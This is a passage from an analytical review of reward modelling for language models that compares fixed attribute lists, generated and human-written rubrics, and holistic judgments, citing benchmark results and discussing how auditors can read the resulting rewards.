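| Avoids threats, including hints of a complaint | Yes | No |

A developer could add "warmth" to the fixed list instead, but warmth matters less in a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, so its weight would have to change with the prompt. The rubric's weakness is that the result depends on which criteria its writer thinks of. If the writer had replaced the last two criteria with "mentions the relevant rules" and "explains what happens if the noise continues", B would have won, and the breakdown would have looked just as reasonable.

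### Adding attributes

Go and colleagues wrote their 14 features by hand. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find equally good ones. GPT-4o compared responses with randomly chosen others and proposed descriptions of how they differed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the descriptions that best helped a smaller language model predict the text of the responses. They used only preferred responses, 1,000 from each dataset, so GPT-4o never compared a preferred response with its rejected alternative. They then scored and weighted the features much as Go and colleagues had, with GPT-4 as the rater.

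| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by hand | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

At equal length, the automatic list matches the hand-written one on SHP and trails it by 3.4 points on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the automatic list leads by 2.0 points on SHP but still trails by 0.8 points on HH-RLHF. The hand-written list includes a broad question about helpfulness, which may account for some of its lead on HH-RLHF.

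The win rates come from the same kind of test that Go and colleagues ran, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Win rates did not improve as the list grew, and on SHP they fell from 68.5% with 14 features to 55% with 50. The five-feature model was also the most robust on SHP. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that models with more features fitted noise in that dataset.

Other long lists have also shown diminishing returns. Movva and colleagues gained nothing by going from 32 features to 128, and Cao and colleagues lost only about a point by cutting 87 attributes to six. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, provide a mathematical reason. In their analysis, each criterion votes for one of two responses and a weighted sum of the votes decides. If every criterion favors the better response on average, and its errors are not too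 extreme, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

e^(−S/2), where S = (w₁μ₁ + … + w_mμ_m)² / V

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, μ_k measures how strongly it favors the better response on average, and V is the variance of the combined errors. In the simple case where all m criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, S is the value for a single criterion multiplied by

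m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This factor works as an effective number of criteria. If ρ is 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5 independent ones, 20 count as 3.0, and adding more can never raise the count above 3.3. Adding one criterion that measures something new can therefore help more than adding a dozen that overlap with the rest. Adding a criterion that favors the worse response weakens the list.

A fixed list can do well if its criteria are chosen with this in mind. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, built one from only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote criteria that might explain the choice, and revised them if a judge using them picked the wrong response. The researchers then selected about 60 criteria that overlapped as little as possible and grouped them under five headings. With this list in its prompt, an LLM judge based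 on Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 on RewardBench 2, up from 74.4 without it. A scalar model with the same base, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2.

Using a fixed list evidently didn't prevent high accuracy on this benchmark. But the judge in Xie and colleagues' system reads the criteria and then gives an overall verdict, instead of adding up scores. The judge scored 74.4 without any list, and its holistic judgment can make up for whatever the 60 criteria omit.

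### When a model writes the rubric

Rubrics written for each prompt often make judges less accurate, even though they should avoid the limits of a fixed list. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write criteria from the prompt alone, then gave those criteria to a judge along with the responses. Rubric-ARM-8B, one of the systems they tested, pairs a model trained to write rubrics with one trained to judge by them. The RewardBench 2 scores leave out the Ties category.

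| Judge | Rubric writer | RewardBench 2, no rubric | RewardBench 2, rubric | RewardBench, no rubric | RewardBench, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 57.0 | 51.6 | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 62.0 | 60.8 | 85.5 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 89.7 | 88.0 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons. The averages also combine gains in some categories with losses in others. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, the judge's average on RewardBench 2 stayed at 57.0, but its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on Precise Instruction Following and fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on Safety. A rubric can remind a judge to check for a forbidden letter, but a judge given a list of what a complete answer should contain will probably mark down a refusal of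 a harmful request.

Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify the failures of Qwen3-8B when it used its own rubrics. The rubric lacked an important criterion in 34.2% of these failures and had misaligned or rigid criteria in another 24.1%. The researchers' explanation is that the model sees only the prompt when it writes the rubric, so it can't anticipate how the responses will differ.

Results were better with one fixed guide for each benchmark category, which a language model wrote after studying 100 labeled cases. With these guides, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5 on RewardBench 2. Guides with only written principles, and no procedure for applying them, did almost as well, at 69.8. Whether a guide worked on another category depended on how similar the two categories were. Guides for mathematics and reasoning raised accuracy on each other's items by about 10 to 32 points, but using the Focus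 guide on Factuality items lowered accuracy by 21 points.

The average effect of generated rubrics can be small because good and poor ones cancel out. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested two 8-billion-parameter judges on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. They generated five rubrics for each pair, had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5, and studied 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one. For a judge based on Tulu 3, good rubrics raised accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5%, while poor ones lowered it to 39.6%. For one based on Qwen3, good rubrics raised accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, while poor ones lowered it to 49.3%. Randomly chosen rubrics changed accuracy by no more than two points.

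GPT-5 was told which response was correct, and rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished it from the other. Some of the benefit of a "good" rubric is therefore built into how it was rated, and a developer who doesn't know which response is correct can't select rubrics this way. Kawabata and Sugawara instead trained the writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to ignore misleading ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Tulu judge was 58.3% accurate, compared with 55.0% for a similar judge that used no rubrics. The Qwen judge was 78.5% accurate, compared with 74.7% for a similar judge without rubrics.

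Another option is to use a checklist only when the judge is unsure. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight judges evaluate each item ten times and applied a checklist only if the verdicts were inconsistent. They tested six ways of writing the checklists, which gave 48 combinations of judge and method. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of these combinations when the judges compared pairs, but in none when they rated single responses. No method of writing the checklists was best in every case.

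### What human-written rubrics can do

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better rubric writer would help a judge. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, including many in which the worse response was much longer or better formatted. Experts who had not seen the responses wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Each judge was then tested with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. The table shows how often each judge chose the response that people preferred.

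| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. So for these pairs, people who had read the prompt could name most of what made the better response better. The judges' own rubrics also helped, unlike in most of Yue and colleagues' tests, perhaps because any explicit criterion helps when attractive formatting would otherwise mislead the judge. Safety was again an exception. Gemini 3 Flash was right on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with generated rubrics, compared with about 90% with human rubrics.

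In one of the benchmark's prompts, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to identify the missing information and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

Writing more criteria did not fix such problems. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated criteria instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human-written criteria per prompt. Across five methods, the generated criteria covered 26% to 54% of the human-written ones, and most matched none of them. Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong, since a criterion can be valid even if the experts left it out.

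The team chose pairs in which a careful reader could find a clear failure, and a senior reviewer removed subjective criteria from the rubrics, so the results don't show that people can name 85% of ordinary preference. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no checks may miss degrees of quality in creative writing. The remaining 15% includes a case in which the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required but chose it anyway for its better explanation, so not all of that 15% is unnamed preference.

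*RubricRAG* (2026) also finds that human-written rubrics for individual prompts help judges more than coarser rubrics or none, and that model-generated rubrics tend to be generic. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar prompts narrows the gap between its rubrics and human ones but does not close it.

A generated rubric can partly predict expert scores without describing what the experts want. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested rubrics written by the language model Qwen3.8-27B. These rubrics overlapped moderately with expert rubrics and correlated with expert scores, but revising responses to satisfy them did not improve the expert scores at all.

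### Criteria drawn from the responses

The more successful methods let the rubric writer see responses as well as the prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, had a large language model analyze both responses in a preference pair, quote passages as evidence, and turn the differences into a short rubric. They discarded rubrics that led a judge to the wrong choice and trained a smaller model on the rest to write rubrics for new pairs. The table compares three versions of a judge based on Qwen3-8B. In the second version, the rubric writer was trained on rubrics written without the detailed analysis.

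| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric without the analysis | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric from the analysis | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The analysis adds 6.8 points to the average and 11.1 points on RM-Bench, with only 3,000 training examples. The gain over no rubric is harder to interpret because the baseline varies between studies. Without rubrics, Qwen3-8B scores 79.7 on RewardBench in this study, 82.4 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 89.1 in Kawabata and Sugawara's. The scores probably differ because the teams used different prompts and let the model reason for different lengths of time. Some of a rubric's gain over a weak baseline might come from a better prompt.

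Seeing the responses helps a rubric writer catch faults that nobody would anticipate. One RM-Bench prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer response breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge praised that response as comprehensive. With the generated rubric, which requires a summary that isn't cut off and has no unrequested headings, the judge chose the shorter one. But a rubric writer that sees both responses can form an overall preference, then produce criteria to justify it. We can't tell from Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures whether the rubric guided the decision or justified one already made.

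Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by using eight sample responses to the prompt instead of the two under comparison. A language model proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards redundant criteria and any that favor a weak model's responses over GPT-4o's. On average, the list grows from about seven criteria to 20. Finally, the method weights the criteria so that overlapping ones don't count several times.

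| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human votes | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

JudgeBench contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The human votes come from PPE, and the full method predicts them 4.0 to 6.6 points better than the same judge without criteria. This is good evidence that written criteria can capture parts of open-ended choices that a judge would otherwise miss. But the filter decides which criteria to keep by using an overall verdict that GPT-4o's responses are generally better.

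In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model lists the ways that trial responses to a prompt could fail and turns them into a weighted checklist. On RewardBench, these checklists score higher than ArmoRM in Chat Hard (80.7 to 76.8) but lower in Chat (90.0 to 96.9), Reasoning (88.5 to 97.3) and Safety (71.4 to 90.5).

The checklists were more useful for training. A chatbot trained on checklist scores improved on all five benchmarks. It did better on four of them than a chatbot trained on the same judge's ratings of UltraFeedback's four fixed aspects. On the fifth, AlpacaEval, its raw win rate was higher but its length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower. A scalar reward model produced larger gains on two of the five benchmarks but made the chatbot worse at following precise instructions. Because the judge was the same, the comparison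 with the four aspects on balance favors prompt-specific criteria over a short general list. However, it measures how well the resulting chatbots perform, not how well either list predicts people's choices.

### The cost to an auditor

A rubric for a single prompt can be easier to check than a set of general scores. A reader can see whether a message to the neighbor hints at a complaint, whereas a rating of 2 for complexity takes more interpretation. But an auditor usually wants to know what the system rewards across all prompts. With a fixed list and fixed weights, she can read the whole policy once. The checklist study generated lists for 130,000 prompts, so even at four criteria per list, she would have to read more than half a million criteria.

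She could read a sample, but omissions would be hard to spot. If a fixed list for the hotel-booking chatbot has no attribute for stating the full price, anyone can see the gap. But when a model writes the rubrics, full price may appear in most of them and be missing from some, so two travelers who ask nearly the same question could have their replies graded by different standards. That difference comes from the rubric writer's unnamed parameters rather than from a person's decision, much as ArmoRM's weights come from the parameters of its gate.

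Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, observe that fixed principles have to suit every input, while prompt-specific rubrics depend on the reliability of both the rubric writer and the judge. Anyone auditing a system that uses prompt-specific rubrics therefore has to check two models. In Kawabata and Sugawara's method, the judge can also reject the rubric and decide without one, which leaves the auditor no criteria to inspect.

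Some designs keep part of the list fixed. In early tests, chatbots learned to write overviews instead of the response itself, so the checklist researchers added a criterion to every list requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context. *Open Rubric System* (2026) goes further by using an explicit meta-rubric to govern how a model writes criteria for each pair of responses. An auditor can review the meta-rubric as a policy, but must still sample individual pairs to check whether the criteria follow it.

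## Grading by criteria compared with judging the whole

People may judge responses differently when they score separate qualities than when they simply say which response they like better. If so, a model trained on attribute scores will miss part of their overall preferences, however well it predicts the scores. Researchers have compared the two methods in studies of lawyers, art experts and chatbot users, but most of these studies vary more than the judging method.

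### Lawyers who graded by rubric and by choice

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a credit agreement. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three quality levels. At each level, its instructions gave six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, the same setting of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers therefore had an intended order that didn't depend on either grading method.

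Each lawyer alternated between rubric tasks and choice tasks. On rubric tasks, the lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On choice tasks, the lawyer compared the three answers two at a time and picked the better answer in each pair. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Choices | Rubric scores |
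|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two accuracy measures differ so much because the rank correlation pools many judgments. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a two-thirds chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Pooling turns a modest advantage per judgment into a nearly perfect ranking, which is useful for a benchmark. For a reward model trained on single choices, the relevant figure is the 66.9% accuracy of individual judgments.

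The rubrics failed mainly because their criteria usually did not separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared an excellent answer with an intermediate one on a single criterion, the two received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. In five rubrics the researchers examined, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities, but most of these concerned completeness. On a criterion such as "identifies the notice deadline", a memo that states the date gets the same credit as one that also explains what the client loses by missing it.

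The choices also have a weakness, because the better answers were almost always longer. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-quality answer in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, and 12 of the lawyers judged those pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

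The researchers estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

- win rate before = 50% + other differences + length
- win rate after = 50% + other differences − length

Length then accounts for 13.3 points of the original advantage and everything else for 7.0. If the two answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time, with a margin of error from just above 50% to 63%. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although those come from different comparisons and may also have benefited from length. The rewritten answers may have gained substance along with words, so the 13.3 points may not all be bias. Even so, much less of the advantage is left to attribute to qualities that lawyers recognize but can't put into words.

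The results by seniority also count against the explanation that lawyers' choices drew on tacit expertise. If that were so, senior lawyers should have picked the higher-level answer more often. Instead, lawyers with 20 or more years of experience picked it only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or they may have disagreed that the "excellent" answers were better.

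### Criteria and comparison changed together

In JudgmentBench, lawyers either applied criteria to one answer at a time or judged two whole answers side by side. The two methods therefore differ both in whether lawyers used criteria and in how many answers they judged at once.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| By criteria | Score the answer on each criterion | Compare the answers on each criterion |
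| As a whole | Give the answer an overall grade | Pick the better answer |

The lawyers' choices might have been more accurate because they judged each answer as a whole or because they could compare two answers. Only the first explanation would count against lists of attributes. Comparing is often easier than rating because people use rating scales differently. One lawyer's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, even if both would pick the same answer.

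Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, kept the criteria the same and changed only the format. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions (brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality), both by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing paintings in pairs. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.697 for the ratings and 0.795 for rankings derived from the comparisons. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and dimension, and the advantage remained when both methods used the same number of judgments. The gap tended to be larger on subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. So people can keep a hard-to-define quality as a named criterion and judge it more consistently by comparing than by rating.

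The rating format can also change the verdict. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated two responses together on a 7-point scale. The order of these ratings was inconsistent with the order from rating each response alone in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both methods used overall ratings, so a list of criteria can't have caused the inconsistency.

Most evidence comparing grading by criteria with judging the whole comes from language models acting as graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares one overall rubric with separate rubrics for each criterion. On one essay topic, most of the separate rubrics agreed with human graders slightly better than the overall rubric did, with rank correlations of up to 0.464 against 0.437. On two other topics, most agreed less well. In a test of instruction following,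 GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.536 when it judged the whole response and 0.167 when it judged by criteria. The paper attributes such differences to the complexity of the criteria and the way the scores are combined, so the lower agreement may come from the aggregation rule.

Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites a study that fills the table's remaining cell. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. With a detailed rubric, the models' grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93. Comparing exams in pairs with the same rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time.

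Nagl takes this to mean that a grader can compare answers and still use criteria. But it doesn't support comparison as the explanation for the lawyers' results, because comparison brought no gain here. The result also may not apply to human graders, because GPT-5 was the judge and this avoids the problem of 17 people each using a scale differently. Nagl also objects that JudgmentBench's rubrics had not been validated against graded answers, and that its quality levels raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are designed to detect that. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed qualities and found a similar advantage for choices, but only with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

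Together, these studies weaken JudgmentBench as evidence against lists. The advantage of choices probably comes partly from comparison and partly from length. Measuring what remains would require the same people to grade answers of equal length in all four ways.

### What people say matters and what they reward

The lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955, describes how people combine cues to judge a quality they can't observe directly. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about a medicine can't see whether the answer is accurate, so they infer accuracy from its detail, confident tone and many numbers. The model separates the cues in the text from the qualities the reader perceives, and both from the overall judgment.

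Researchers estimate how much each cue matters to a judge by showing the judge many cases, recording the cues and verdicts, and fitting a regression. They then ask the judge to state the weights and compare these with the fitted ones. Go and colleagues used the same regression to fit 14 features to people's choices, but didn't ask for stated weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarizes the older studies as finding that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can mean that people lack insight, that they judge inconsistently, or that the researcher measured the wrong cues.

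Chen and colleagues applied this method to PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first used sliders to show how important it was that an AI's responses be, for example, factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100, with up to four models answering each prompt. The researchers measured twelve features of the text: seven as stand-ins for the seven attributes on the sliders, and five that the survey had not asked about. The table shows how much a typical increase in a feature (one standard deviation) changed the rating when the other features stayed the same.

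| Feature of the text | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases that express caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did. A list based on what people say they want would have left out the feature with the largest effect. But length, formatting and refusals are easy to name, so a developer could add them to the list.

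People's stated priorities also did not predict how they weighted the stand-ins, though there was some sign of a link for helpfulness. For example, participants who called factuality especially important did not reliably favor responses that scored high on its stand-in more than other participants did. But the stand-ins are crude. The one for factuality counts numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to whether participants thought a response was factual.

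Chen and colleagues also tested other people's perceptions in place of the stand-ins. For each language model, they averaged how factual, creative or safe other participants had found its responses. Participants who gave an attribute higher priority rated models more highly when others perceived them as strong on it. The average coefficient for this link was 0.85, compared with 0.00 for the stand-ins. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so it doesn't just reflect a liking for good models in general.

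This favors lists, because it suggests that people attach similar meanings to names such as "creative" and that the names relate to what people reward. It also suggests that attribute scores should come from readers' perceptions rather than from counting words. The evidence is limited because the averages describe whole models rather than single responses, and models that people found strong on one attribute were usually strong on the others.

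More specific statements better predicted people's weights. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities on the seven sliders didn't predict the weight they gave length.

None of this personal information helped much in predicting choices. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Adding slider settings lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points in one version and raised it by 0.02 in another. Of this information, participants' written feedback helped most, adding 0.13 points. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

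Although the gains were small, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much participants cared about length. A typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their weights reliably. Some PRISM participants also gave different scores to the same response when they saw it twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classifies 57% of these inconsistencies as cases where the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference, and another 32% as cases where legitimate ways of judging the response could conflict.

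### How an overall impression affects the parts

Attribute ratings can agree with an overall verdict because the verdict influenced them. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly on everything, from intelligence to physique. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found signs of a halo effect in ratings of chatbot responses. As an attention check, they sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no less factual than usual, and they had instructed annotators to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. They did not report more repetition or formatting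 errors, so the halo effect applied to only some attributes.

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and did their own error check on 300 examples. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. In a separate experiment, one group of annotators marked ten kinds of error while another gave overall scores. A regression of the overall scores on the marked errors gave refusals the largest weight and factual errors a much smaller one. Factual errors may have had less weight because annotators failed to notice them, not because they cared little about facts.

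Even experts may show a halo effect, in which their judgment of one attribute influences their judgment of another. *SurveyLens* (2026) describes a study in which experts compared AI-written literature surveys separately on outline, content and references. Their verdicts on content matched those on outline 69.4% of the time, but matched those on references only 55.6% of the time. The paper suggests that headings and section titles influenced how experts judged the content. A survey with a good outline may also have better content, so the figures don't prove a halo effect.

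The halo effect makes a list of attributes look more complete than it is. If raters dislike a response for a reason that isn't on the list and mark it down for correctness as a result, the correctness score will help predict their choice. Their overall opinion has leaked into the score before any model is trained. High accuracy in predicting choices is therefore weaker evidence for a list if the raters were also forming an overall opinion than if each rater judged only one attribute.

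### When two responses tie on helpfulness

HelpSteer2 provides a closer comparison than the lawyers, because each annotator rated two responses and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs that tied on helpfulness.

The correlation may overstate the agreement between the two methods. Annotators rated each response on all five attributes first, so they could choose the response they had just rated higher. Because helpfulness is nearly an overall verdict, the correlation also provides little information about the narrower attributes.

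Zhilin Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as support for their view that choices make finer distinctions than a five-point scale. The figure might mean that the ratings missed a preference in almost half of the ties, but some of it could be due to chance. The form had no option for "equally good", so annotators who saw no difference still had to pick a side. If three annotators choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three will agree a quarter of the time.

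The chance that random judgments look like a consistent preference rises when a pair had more than three annotators, because the team kept only the three most similar judgments. With four random judgments, at least three agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the pair always appears to have a consistent preference.

Where the preferences are real, the guidelines suggest possible reasons for them. Zhilin Wang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. Length and clarity are close to verbosity and coherence, two of the five rated attributes, so a model that used those ratings could break some of the ties. Formatting has no rating of its own, although it would be easy to name as an attribute. In one example from the guidelines, a response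 about photosynthesis is "slightly better" partly because of its style and formatting.

Annotators' written reasons also mostly matched the list. A language model classified 90.1% of them as discussing a quality related to the five attributes, 5.9% as discussing style, such as friendliness or humor, and 1.4% as discussing agreement with the user. But the guidelines had told annotators what to look for, and Zhilin Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on substance to those guidelines. When a developer defines a good response by a list, people's choices will fit the list better than their unguided preferences would.

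People's stated reasons also reflect how they perceive a response more than what is in the text. In PRISM, participants who said they chose a response because it was factual usually rated it as factual, but their reasons had almost no connection to measured features such as length. Someone can sincerely believe they chose a response for its accuracy when extra detail only made it seem accurate. An attribute model trained on such ratings may reproduce the same mistake.

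### When adding up scores beats an expert

The best support for lists in the older literature comes from studies where the right answer was known. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) reviewed cases in which experts predicted outcomes such as students' grades in graduate school. Weighted sums of the same information generally predicted the outcomes better than the experts did. Even equal weights worked well, provided each weight had the correct sign. A formula fitted to an expert's judgments often predicted better than the expert, because it applied the expert's weights consistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters but poor at combining it.

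On this view, attribute scores and overall choices differ partly because some of the choices are mistakes. A homebuyer who cares most about a short commute may choose a house with a longer commute because the sun was out during the visit. Adding up the buyer's own ratings would have avoided that mistake.

Dawes could check experts' judgments against students' actual grades, but preferences have no such outside measure. When a buyer's choice conflicts with the list, only repeated choices can show whether the buyer had a lapse or the list left something out. If the buyer keeps choosing sunny houses even on cloudy days, light matters to them and the list should include it.

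JudgmentBench has an outside standard, the intended order of the answers, and the summed scores matched it poorly. This is consistent with Dawes's results, which concern how to combine items that already predict the outcome. Good and mediocre answers received the same points on most of the lawyers' criteria, and changing the weights of those criteria cannot separate answers that score the same on them.

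## Where the unexplained part sits inside the model

When developers train an attribute model to predict overall choices, they penalize every wrong prediction, even when the list omits the quality behind the choice. If people favor a quality that isn't on the list, training will fit that quality with any part of the model that can register it. The model's design determines where the unnamed quality ends up and how likely an auditor is to find it.

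### Three designs

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the ratings that careful raters would give a response if each of them judged only one attribute. In a model with no residual, the reward depends on nothing else:

R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k

Each entry in the breakdown means what its name says, but the model can't predict any part of a choice that the ratings leave out. An explicit residual, u, removes that limit:

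R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + u

The residual can depend on anything in the prompt and the response. An auditor can see how much of the reward falls outside the named attributes, but not what that part consists of.

Many attribute models have no such term, but nothing keeps their scores equal to the ratings either. Each score s_i is then the rating plus some leakage, l_i:

R = w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k = (w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k) + (w₁l₁ + … + w_k l_k)

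The second bracket has the same function as u. A model with an explicit residual can give each response the same reward as a model with leaking scores. The first model keeps the unnamed part as a separate term, while the second divides it among the scores for the named attributes.

### How a "correctness" score comes to reward confidence

Suppose a home-repair company builds a reward model with two attributes, correctness weighted 0.8 and clarity weighted 0.4. Plumbers rate sample replies from 0 to 4, and the model learns to reproduce their ratings. The company then trains the whole model, including the part that scores the attributes, on customers' choices. When two replies are equally correct and clear, customers pick the more confident one 60% of the time.

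A customer asks why a radiator is cold at the top. Both replies recommend bleeding it, and the plumbers would rate both 3 for correctness and 3 for clarity. One reply adds "this will fix it" and the other "this usually fixes it". With equal rewards, the model gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and its average penalty on such pairs is 0.693. A reward gap of 0.4 would raise the confident reply's chance to 60% and cut the average penalty to 0.673, so training pushes the rewards apart.

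The list has no attribute for confidence, so the model can only account for the confident reply's advantage by raising an existing score. Raising correctness by 0.5 is enough, but clarity has half the weight and would have to rise by a full point. If the confident replies in the plumbers' sample were usually the correct ones, the correctness score already responds to confident wording, so it is even easier to raise. The table shows how each design would account for the advantage.

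| Design | Gap under "correctness" | Gap under "clarity" | Gap under "unexplained" | Predicted chance that the confident reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0 | 0 | no such entry | 50% |
| Explicit residual | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | 60% |
| Leaking scores | +0.40 | 0 | no such entry | 60% |

When scores leak, the breakdown adds up exactly and nothing looks unexplained. This is harmful when a confident reply is slightly wrong. If the plumbers would rate that reply 2.7 for correctness and a cautious, accurate one 3.0, the model scores the confident reply 3.2. An auditor who trusts the label will conclude that the confident reply won because it was more accurate, even though it was less accurate.

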